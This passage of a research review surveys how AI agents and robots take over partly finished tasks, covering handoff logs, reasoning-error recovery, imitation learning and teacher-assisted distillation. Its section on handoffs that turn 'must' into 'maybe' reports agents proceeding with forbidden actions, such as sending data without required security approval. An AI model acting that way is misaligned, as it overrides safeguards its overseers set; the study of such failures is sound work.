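They had a Qwen model start each repair and stopped it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished repairs. Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral each took over every repair four times, once with the files alone and once with each of three records. Activity in the table counts each action the successor took and each result it got back.

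| Successor | Solved, files only | Solved, full log | Solved, summary | Solved, structured notes | Median activity, files only | Median activity, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% | 175 | 73 |

The log cut activity by 57% to 59%, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The log made the opening prompt about 12 times as long as with the files alone, but the successor processed less than about half as much text overall because it needed far fewer steps to orient itself. The savings were similar when the experimenters ran 40 of the handoffs three times each.

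The effect on success rates is less certain. The log raised the rates of all three successors by more than chance would easily explain, but the notes clearly did so only for Devstral. The statistical tests treat the 181 handoffs as independent, although a single task can contribute up to three, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

Across all three successors, the log led to 50 more solved runs. Of these, 23 came from the 330 runs that began with an unfinished repair, where the success rate rose from 18% to 25%. Another 15 came from runs where the repair already worked and the successor only had to leave it intact. The other 12 came from just 30 runs in which the predecessor had broken something that used to work.

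The log helped most when the successor took over after a failed test, which leaves no trace in the files. In that case, it raised Devstral's success rate from 19.4% to 38.7% and Qwen's from 35.5% to 48.4%. When the successor took over after only a first edit, the log raised Qwen's rate by 1.3 points.

Notes sometimes left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Some successors also trusted the predecessor's interpretation and followed it into a dead end, even though every prompt included an instruction to treat the record as "not ground truth" and check it.

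### Continuing another model's conversation

A successor can always ignore the record, so any harm comes from how it uses what it reads.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models write the last turn of conversations that other models had begun. They compared each model's scores with its scores when it wrote the whole conversation. They used two tests, CoQA and Multi-IF. CoQA has ten questions about a passage, and the last answer is scored by the words it shares with a reference answer. Multi-IF adds requirements such as length or keywords over three turns, and a conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them. Each of the 72 ordered pairs of models did 200 conversations from each test.

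Changing the model moved the Multi-IF success rate by between −7.6 and +13.1 points, and the CoQA score by between −4.5 and +4.2 points. For comparison, GPT-5-mini alone beats the smaller GPT-5-nano by 10 points on Multi-IF. On each test, about a quarter of the 72 effects were statistically significant at the 95% level, whereas chance alone would produce three or four.

The largest fall on CoQA came when DeepSeek-V3.2 took over after nine answers by GPT-5-nano. DeepSeek could still see the passage, so it had all the evidence it needed. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it treated the earlier answers as settled and stayed consistent with them instead of going back to the passage. For example, if an earlier answer confused two sisters in the story, DeepSeek might answer a later question about what "she" did next by describing the wrong sister. This effect, called anchoring, fits the results,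 but the experiment didn't test it directly, as it could have by correcting the earlier answers.

Anchoring can also help. GPT-5-nano met all the Multi-IF requirements in 33% of conversations when it worked alone, and in 46% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two turns. GPT-5-nano may have continued a pattern in Sonnet's replies that already met the requirements. Some of the gain may instead come from Sonnet's own turns, since the score also depends on how well they met the early requirements.

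Most of the variation follows a simple formula:

effect of A handing over to B ≈ μ + α(A) + β(B).

Here μ is the average effect, α(A) is how much A's conversations help or harm successors in general, and β(B) is how well B copes with other models' conversations. The formula predicts about 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF for pairs not used to fit it. Models that were good predecessors on one test tended to be good predecessors on the other (correlation about 0.6), but success as a successor carried over much less (about 0.2).

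Part of the fit is automatic, because all eight effects for a given successor are calculated by subtracting the same solo score. If that score was low by chance, every handoff to that model looks better than it was.

### Recovering from a misleading passage

A record can contain reasoning that leads away from the answer. When Li and Goyal inserted off-topic passages into models' reasoning, some of the most capable models were among the worst at recovering. The average recovery rate was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding.

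The passage did the most damage at the start of the reasoning, where models usually do little more than restate the question. When Li and Goyal kept that opening paragraph, all but two models recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average. The other two, AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, improved but stayed below 60%. The question was in the prompt throughout, so many of the failures seem to come from losing track of which problem to solve.

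von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came closer to a real predecessor's mistakes by altering one step in correct reasoning. They tried seven alterations, including a faulty calculation, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated line of thought. Nine open-weight models then continued from their own altered reasoning, on problems that all of them could solve. In most conditions they reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly every problem, though their reasoning sometimes became more than three times as long.

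Larger models recovered better in von Recum and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict Li and Goyal's results. But for the four models that appear in both studies, recovery also generally rose with size in Li and Goyal's test, from 60.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.5% at 7 billion, 81.4% at 8 billion and 79.7% at 32 billion. Li and Goyal's most surprising results came from models that von Recum and colleagues didn't test. The disturbances also differed in size. Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a complete line of reasoning, while von Recum and colleagues usually altered a single step and left correct work before it.

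The models made more mistakes when another model reworded the reasoning, even though the meaning stayed the same. The reworded version had fewer phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". A summary that states a tentative finding confidently might have a similar effect on a successor.

Mistakes that a model makes by itself are harder to escape. In an experiment described in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, cut each attempt at ten points, and had the model continue 16 times from each point. In the examples shown, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later cut and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) similarly found that a model continuing from a flawed solution typically follows much the same wrong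 reasoning.

An inserted error contradicts the correct reasoning before it, while a model's own error follows from something the model had already accepted. A different model might catch an error that its predecessor missed, so these experiments may overstate how hard it is to recover when one model takes over from another.

### Building on correct reasoning

Li and Goyal also tested whether models can use a good record. They took problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, gave it the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, and let it finish. They left out the five best models, which could already solve nearly all the problems. On mathematics problems too hard for all ten remaining models, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time with this help.

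The rates were higher on problems chosen separately for each model, averaging 26.7%. However, 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer, so building on the reasoning may account for only about 8 points. Some models rejected a correct answer in the passage and then gave a wrong one. In coding, the best model reached 47.3% on the shared problems.

These low rates don't show that weaker models generally fail to benefit from a stronger predecessor. Li and Goyal deliberately chose problems beyond the successor's ability, and the remaining steps may also have been too hard for it. A coding agent also inherits files it can run and test, and it may be able to do the remaining work.

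### Past errors and new ones

A record full of mistakes can make further mistakes more likely even when the successor doesn't need to rely on them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that requires almost no planning. On each turn, the model looks up a word's number in a list and adds it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the planted errors didn't make later answers wrong by themselves.

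Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because language models learn to produce the most probable continuation of a text, and a series of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

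Earlier mistakes didn't affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A model without this reasoning step did better when it could see only the most recent turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks used up space and introduced new errors.

A successor that receives a predecessor's log as if it were its own conversation is in a similar position. But many coding agents now reason before they act, which protected Qwen3 from self-conditioning. Coding agents also have to refer back to the log to continue a repair, which Qwen3 didn't need to do in the adding task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much self-conditioning matters after a handoff.

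Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These figures rest on judgement, and an agent may instead repeat a mistake because it can't find an alternative.

### Requirements that turn into suggestions

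A handoff summary can leave out dead ends and errors, but it can also weaken something the predecessor had got right. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor, but the required security approval is missing. A model with access to all the information correctly flagged the problem. Another model wrote a handoff describing the approval as a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The model that received this handoff noted that the approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway.

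The study covered 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run, a model had correctly identified the requirement before the handoff. The table shows how often the handoff weakened or lost the requirement, and how often the next model then chose a forbidden action.

| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it in full | 0% | 0% |
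| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Followed repeated remarks that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

The record's wording also matters, because the successor needs to know both that approval is missing and that it must not proceed without it. In a separate test, 81.2% of runs with an unrepaired handoff ended in a forbidden action. Adding only a description of the missing approval lowered the rate to 73.4%, while adding a label that marked the issue as a reason to stop lowered it to zero.

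These rates aren't estimates for everyday use, because the experimenters designed the handoffs to put pressure on the requirement. By default, the acting model also treated the handoff as authoritative and didn't see any caveat in it as a reason to stop. On one fixed set of damaged handoffs, telling the acting model to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were still damaged, so a later agent that read them without this instruction could make the same mistake.

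### Why logs help in one study and hurt in another

KC and Budathoki found that the full log raised success rates, while Ganz and colleagues found that it lowered them when a stronger model took over. Both studies used SWE-bench Verified and compared the log with the files alone, so the type of task doesn't explain the difference. KC and Budathoki left out the easiest tasks, but the log made almost no difference to Opus on those tasks.

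The log's format is a more promising explanation, but only a partial one. KC and Budathoki labelled the log as a historical document and told the successor to check it. Ganz and colleagues passed it on as an ordinary conversation, with no sign that the model had changed. But they used this format whether the successor was stronger or weaker than the previous model, and the log hurt the stronger successors and helped the weaker ones. Format can still affect how much the log helps or hurts. In the AgentBaton experiments, strong models usually did better with the log in a searchable file than in the conversation.

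The results of both studies fit an explanation based on the successor's ability relative to the predecessor's. Judging by their scores with the files alone, KC and Budathoki's successors were about as able as the predecessor or weaker, and the weakest, Devstral, gained the most from the log. The table rearranges Ganz and colleagues' results to compare the successor's score with the predecessor's.

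| Handoff | Successor with files only | Successor with files and log | Predecessor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 72.4% | 69.2% | 60.7% |
| Opus to Haiku | 60.9% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| Luna to Sol | 79.7% | 67.5% | 58.7% |
| Sol to Luna | 75.4% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

In every row, the log moves the successor's score towards the predecessor's. For the Claude models, it closes 27% of the gap in one direction and 32% in the other. For the GPT models, the figures are 58% and 54%.

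A simple model would produce this pattern. Suppose the successor adopts the predecessor's view of the problem without checking it in a share a of tasks, and otherwise works as it would from the files alone. If p is the predecessor's success rate and q is the successor's with only the files, the log changes the success rate by

a · (p − q).

The log then helps if the predecessor is more often right than the successor would be without it. The format and the instructions could change a, which sets the size of the effect but not its direction. This account is rough and based on four handoffs, and other explanations could fit them. It also leaves out the value of knowing what has happened so far. When Qwen took over from Qwen, the predecessor was no more able than the successor, so the 6-point gain probably came from restoring information that the interruption had removed.

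The conversations that Khraishi and colleagues studied offer a partial check on whether a stronger predecessor helps the successor. Handoffs from a predecessor with a higher solo score raised the successor's result by an average of 4.4 points on Multi-IF and 1.2 on CoQA, while handoffs from one with a lower score reduced it by 0.4 and 0.5 points. Chance exaggerates this contrast, because a model with an unluckily low solo score will seem both weaker than its predecessor and more improved by the handoff. Relative ability also doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, which did worse on CoQA when it took over from any other model, including three with higher solo scores.

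That study also used a different baseline. It compared another model's conversation with the successor's own, whereas the coding studies compared having a log with having none. A predecessor's log can be worse than the successor's own history and still be better than no log.

A better test would give one successor the logs of several predecessors of different ability, in the same format, and count the tasks it solves. KC and Budathoki ran all nine pairings of their three models, including Devstral handing over to the stronger Qwen, and the log reduced activity in every pairing. But less activity doesn't necessarily mean more solved tasks, since Sol also took fewer steps with Luna's log and solved fewer tasks.

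## How can successors be prepared, or the state repaired first?

A good record helps a successor that lacks information. It helps little if the successor has never practised in the kind of state it receives, and it does not improve a state that is bad for every agent. Designers can give successors practice in unfamiliar states and repair some bad states before the work continues.

### Practising in the states that will come up

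DAgger, the method in which an expert labels the states a learner reaches, works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task several times, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner does the task itself. In some versions, the expert still chooses the action at a random share of steps.
3. The expert goes through every state that came up and gives the right action for each.
4. The learner trains again on these examples together with all the earlier ones.
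5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the designers keep the policy that does best on test runs.

The expert's share of control in step 2 shrinks from round to round. Early learners make many mistakes, and the expert's control keeps them from filling the data with states that later learners will never reach. Ross and colleagues report that dropping the expert's share to zero after the first round often works best.

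They prove that after enough rounds, a number roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

u is the recoverability constant, and ε is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner could achieve on all the states collected. If the learner's network is too simple to match the expert in those states, ε stays high no matter how many labels the expert provides. The theorem also assumes unlimited practice runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee rises to the order of u²T², although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis would lower it.

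DAgger prepares a learner for its own mistakes, not for a predecessor's. If the designers know who the predecessor will be, they can let A do the first k − 1 steps of every practice run, let B finish, and have the expert label B's steps. Ross and colleagues don't consider this case, but the same proof gives

J(A, then B from step k) ≤ J(A, then the expert from step k) + u(T − k + 1)ε,

where ε is now B's rate of disagreement with the expert after the handoff. With 50 steps left, u = 5 and ε = 0.001, B adds at most 0.25 to what the expert would have incurred. The first term on the right still contains all the damage A did, so this kind of practice treats unfamiliar states and leaves bad ones as they were. If A changes, for example through a software update, B may need to practise again.

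The main drawback is that labelling every state takes a lot of the expert's time. People also find it unnatural to steer when a program decides from moment to moment whether their steering has any effect. *HG-DAgger* (2018) therefore lets the person watch the learner, take over when they see it getting into trouble, and hand back control once the trouble is over. The learner trains on what the person did while in control. Compared with DAgger and behaviour cloning, this made training more stable and the learner's behaviour more like a person's.

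Someone now has to watch the whole time, and Bainbridge's argument suggests people do this badly. The learner also gets no correction for mistakes the watcher misses. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes all such methods as trading off the range of states covered, safety and the expert's effort.

The learner can also ask for help. Many systems ask when the learner is uncertain, but Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give an example of this failing in a driving simulator. The uncertainty measure gave no warning before the car in front suddenly turned, and it triggered a request on a curve the learner could already handle. Their method instead learns to predict when a person would step in. It starts from runs in which a person intervened freely, and it treats an intervention as likely wherever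 the learner's action differs clearly from the person's. Requests become rarer as the learner improves. The method did about 40% better on takeovers and learning efficiency than Thrifty-DAgger, an earlier uncertainty-based method. A person still has to supply the first interventions and be ready to take over on request.

### Training for a shared job

An agent that will share a task with a person can do better if it trains only for its own part. An agent trained for the whole task has to compromise between the cases it will handle and the cases the person will handle.

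Okati and colleagues prove that, for single decisions, a model trained on all cases can be improved on its own share when a person handles the others. Training stops when no small change to the model lowers the average error across all cases. At that point, any small change that would reduce error on the machine's cases would increase it equally on the person's. If a person handles those cases, the model's errors on them no longer matter, so it can be changed to do better on the rest. The exception is when small changes don't affect the average error on either group.

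They illustrate this with a model that can fit only one slope but has to predict a curve that switches between a gentle slope and a steep one. Simulated experts make random errors, which are larger in some stretches than in others.

| Model trained for | Rule for sending cases to the expert | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| the whole job | none, the model handles everything | 0.0053 |
| the whole job | best rule for this model | 0.0020 |
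| the shared job | best rule for this model | 0.0009 |
| the shared job | best rule for the whole-job model | 0.0031 |

A model trained for a shared job is very poor at the cases left to the person (last row), so changing the switching rule without retraining the model can lose more than the specialization gained. The same problem arises if the person is away and the model has to handle every case. The method also needs examples of people's answers to the training cases, and it doesn't make the person's cases easier.

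In a sequential task, the machine's actions also determine which states the person receives, and the switch may change how the person acts. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assumed that switching has no effect on the person's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and trains the machine and the switching rule together in two stages. The first stage uses recordings of the person doing the task alone, so nobody has to share control with an untrained machine. In the second, the person and the machine take turns, and the machine and the rule adapt to how the person behaves after a switch.

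The test was a simple driving game with three lanes and 20 steps. The penalty was 2 for driving onto grass, 4 for hitting a stone, and 10 for coming dangerously close to another car. A program stood in for the human. It looked only one step ahead and failed to detect one type of obstacle.

In the first version, the human missed cars and the machine missed grass. Together they did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time. In the second, the human preferred to drive, so each step of machine control carried a penalty of 1. The machine then drove about 25% of the time, mainly to avoid danger. In both versions, though, a machine trained to drive alone was about as good a partner, as long as the switching rule was trained for the pair.

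Joint training had a clear advantage only in the third version, where switching changed the human's behaviour. This human always failed to notice grass and, in the step after taking over, also failed to notice cars. The machine failed to detect stones. In one run, the machine trained to drive alone handed control to the human just before a stone, and the human steered into the path of a car. The jointly trained system kept the machine in control at that point.

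The system learned not to hand over when the human would lack a vital piece of information. It avoided these states without making them any clearer, and the human was no better at taking over than before. The system needed 60,000 recorded runs and another 200,000 with switching, far more than a real person could provide. The experiment therefore shows that adapting to the effects of switching can help, but not that this is practical with people.

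### Returning to a familiar state first

Instead of preparing the successor for an unfamiliar state, someone can first move the task back to a familiar one. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, used this idea to train a two-armed robot. The robot learned from ordinary demonstrations, then worked while an operator watched with virtual-reality controllers. Holding down a button gave the operator control. The operators followed two rules:

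- When the robot is about to fail, first move it back to a state like those in the demonstrations, then complete the current part of the task.
- End the run there.

One task was to put a shirt on a hanger. If the hanger missed the collar, the operator backed it out and inserted it again. In ordinary HG-DAgger-style collection, operators mostly continue from wherever the robot has ended up, which teaches it a new movement from an unfamiliar position.

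Backing out is usually easier to learn than succeeding, because many positions are good enough to start from and very few count as a properly inserted hanger. It also allows repeated attempts. If each attempt works 60% of the time and the robot can always back out, three attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If it manages to back out only 90% of the time, the rate is 89.4%. (Both figures assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely.)

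After training on five hours of data, the robot completed the shirt task in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate took 89 hours. The robots were different, and 60 trials are too few to distinguish the two success rates, but the newer system used far less data. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, the method was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations at the shirt task, and it consistently outperformed HG-DAgger-style collection. They report that it reduces the data needed by up to a factor of ten, but that figure seems to come from the comparison with earlier systems.

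Simulated tests suggest that both rules matter. The operators' data contained three to ten times as much correction as recovery, but one to two times as much when they had to return to a familiar state first. Ending the run after an intervention also led to faster improvement than letting the robot carry on, even without that requirement.

The method mainly addresses unfamiliar states. It also addresses bad states if the robot can undo the damage, so it would not help with a torn shirt. Successful runs take longer because they include retries. The data budget leaves out runs that the robot completed unaided, although an operator had to watch those too.

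### Giving control back

When the operator returns control, the robot becomes the successor. It inherits a state the operator produced, which may differ from both the states in the demonstrations and those the robot reaches by itself. By the handoff identity, returning control raises total error if the robot's average cost-to-go from the states the operator leaves is higher than the operator's from those same states.

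A person may have trouble judging which states suit the robot. Suppose an operator frees a jammed tool and can leave the robot holding it by the handle or by the edge. If the operator continued the task, they would make an average of 0.1 errors from either grip. The robot, which has seen only the handle grip, would make 0.2 from the handle and 1.5 from the edge. The operator's own performance gives them no reason to choose the handle, even though the robot would do much better with it.

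In Cai and colleagues' method, the person keeps control until the learner proposes an action close to the person's own. This tests the learner in the state it is about to receive, which is better than relying on the person's impression. But it tests only one action, and the learner may still go wrong a few steps later. The method works best if the person can quickly take over again.

Hu and colleagues end the run instead of returning control to the robot. If the robot carried on, it would reach the later parts of the task from states that the person had helped to create, and practice there might not help it when it works alone. Ending the run makes sense for a robot that will have no helper. But a robot that people will keep rescuing needs to practice continuing from the states they leave, and the second rule removes that practice. Training under actual switching, as in Straitouri and colleagues'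 second stage, suits such a robot better.

### Teachers that take a turn

Several groups applied similar ideas to language models in 2026. In on-policy distillation, a small student model does a task, and training moves its probabilities for each piece of text towards those of a larger teacher. This resembles DAgger, with the teacher labelling the states that the student reaches. But DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do in every such state. After a series of student mistakes, the history may be unlike anything the teacher would have produced, and the teacher's advice becomes less reliable.

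In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the teacher takes over for single turns. The student proposes a response, and the method computes a score, s, for how much the two models' probabilities differ along it. The teacher replaces the response with probability s/(1 + s), before it affects the environment. A response is therefore replaced 9% of the time if it scores 0.1 and 80% of the time if it scores 4. The student then continues from the result.

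The table shows success rates for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion. The student worked alone in these tests. The first two columns each cover a type of household task in ALFWorld, and ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of science experiments.

| | Place two objects | Examine an object | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1.5% | 36.1% | 6.3% |
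| Standard distillation | 38.7% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Best competing method | 64.7% | 66.5% | 22.2% |
| With teacher interventions | 69.1% | 73.7% | 27.5% |
| Teacher alone | 66.2% | 83.3% | 26.1% |

Standard distillation made the student worse at examining objects, which fits the idea that the teacher's advice can mislead in unfamiliar histories.

The teacher's interventions create a new mismatch, because the student now trains partly on text it would rarely write. Liu and colleagues weight each piece of teacher text by the student's probability of producing it, divided by the teacher's. Without this weighting, the ScienceWorld score was 21.5%. The weighting doesn't correct for the teacher's turns that remain in the histories, but this mismatch shrinks during training as the two models come to agree and the teacher intervenes less often. The method takes modestly more training time than standard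 distillation, and the teacher must be available throughout.

More help from a teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model on mathematics with different amounts of teacher text. The student's best accuracy was 67.0% with no teacher text, 68.5% when the teacher wrote 15.6% of the text, and 64.5% when the teacher wrote 31.5%. In a separate test, deeper interventions kept improving the solutions written during practice, so better practice runs don't necessarily make a better student. With the heaviest intervention, however, the student kept more of its best accuracy as training went on. The 1.5-point gain from moderate help is small and comes from a test with very short answers.

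Their method adjusts the length of each intervention to how much the models disagree and ends the run after the last intervention, much like the robot's second rule. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 47.1%, compared with 41.2% after standard distillation. The responses written during training were 67% shorter, which reduced the computation needed for practice. MOTAB, another method from 2026, is closer to the robot's first rule. Liu and colleagues describe it as returning to the last safe state and then letting the teacher take over.

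### Learning to back out of a failed attempt

A language model can also learn to go back to an earlier step by itself. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, first train a model on correct solutions, then let it explore while a program checks every step. When an attempt fails, the program finds where the model left a workable path, and the model is trained to return to that point. Going back removes the failed steps from the model's context, so the model might repeat them. To prevent this, the program inserts a short note that explains why the attempt failed and summarizes what the model tried.

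Returning to an earlier state repairs a bad one, and the note makes that earlier state easier to understand. In the Sudoku tests, adding notes clearly raised the success rate. Unlike many handoff summaries, these notes come from an exact check rather than a model's assessment of its own work.

The table compares this training with training on correct solutions only. In the hidden maze, the model sees only the exits from its current position and may discover a dead end several moves too late. In Blocksworld, the model restacks blocks.

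| Task | Correct solutions only | With failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden maze | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Small Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Small Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

Backtracking explains only part of these gains. In Blocksworld, it contributed to just over 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only this model solved, so most of the improvement probably came from the additional training examples. Training longer on failed attempts made the model better at choosing where to return to, but usually lowered its success rate in Sudoku.

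The method requires many exploratory runs and a program that can check every step exactly. Such a program is available for a puzzle but rarely for a half-finished code repair. Beresnev and colleagues also tested only models that were backing out of their own attempts, whereas a successor would have to find the last sound point in someone else's work.
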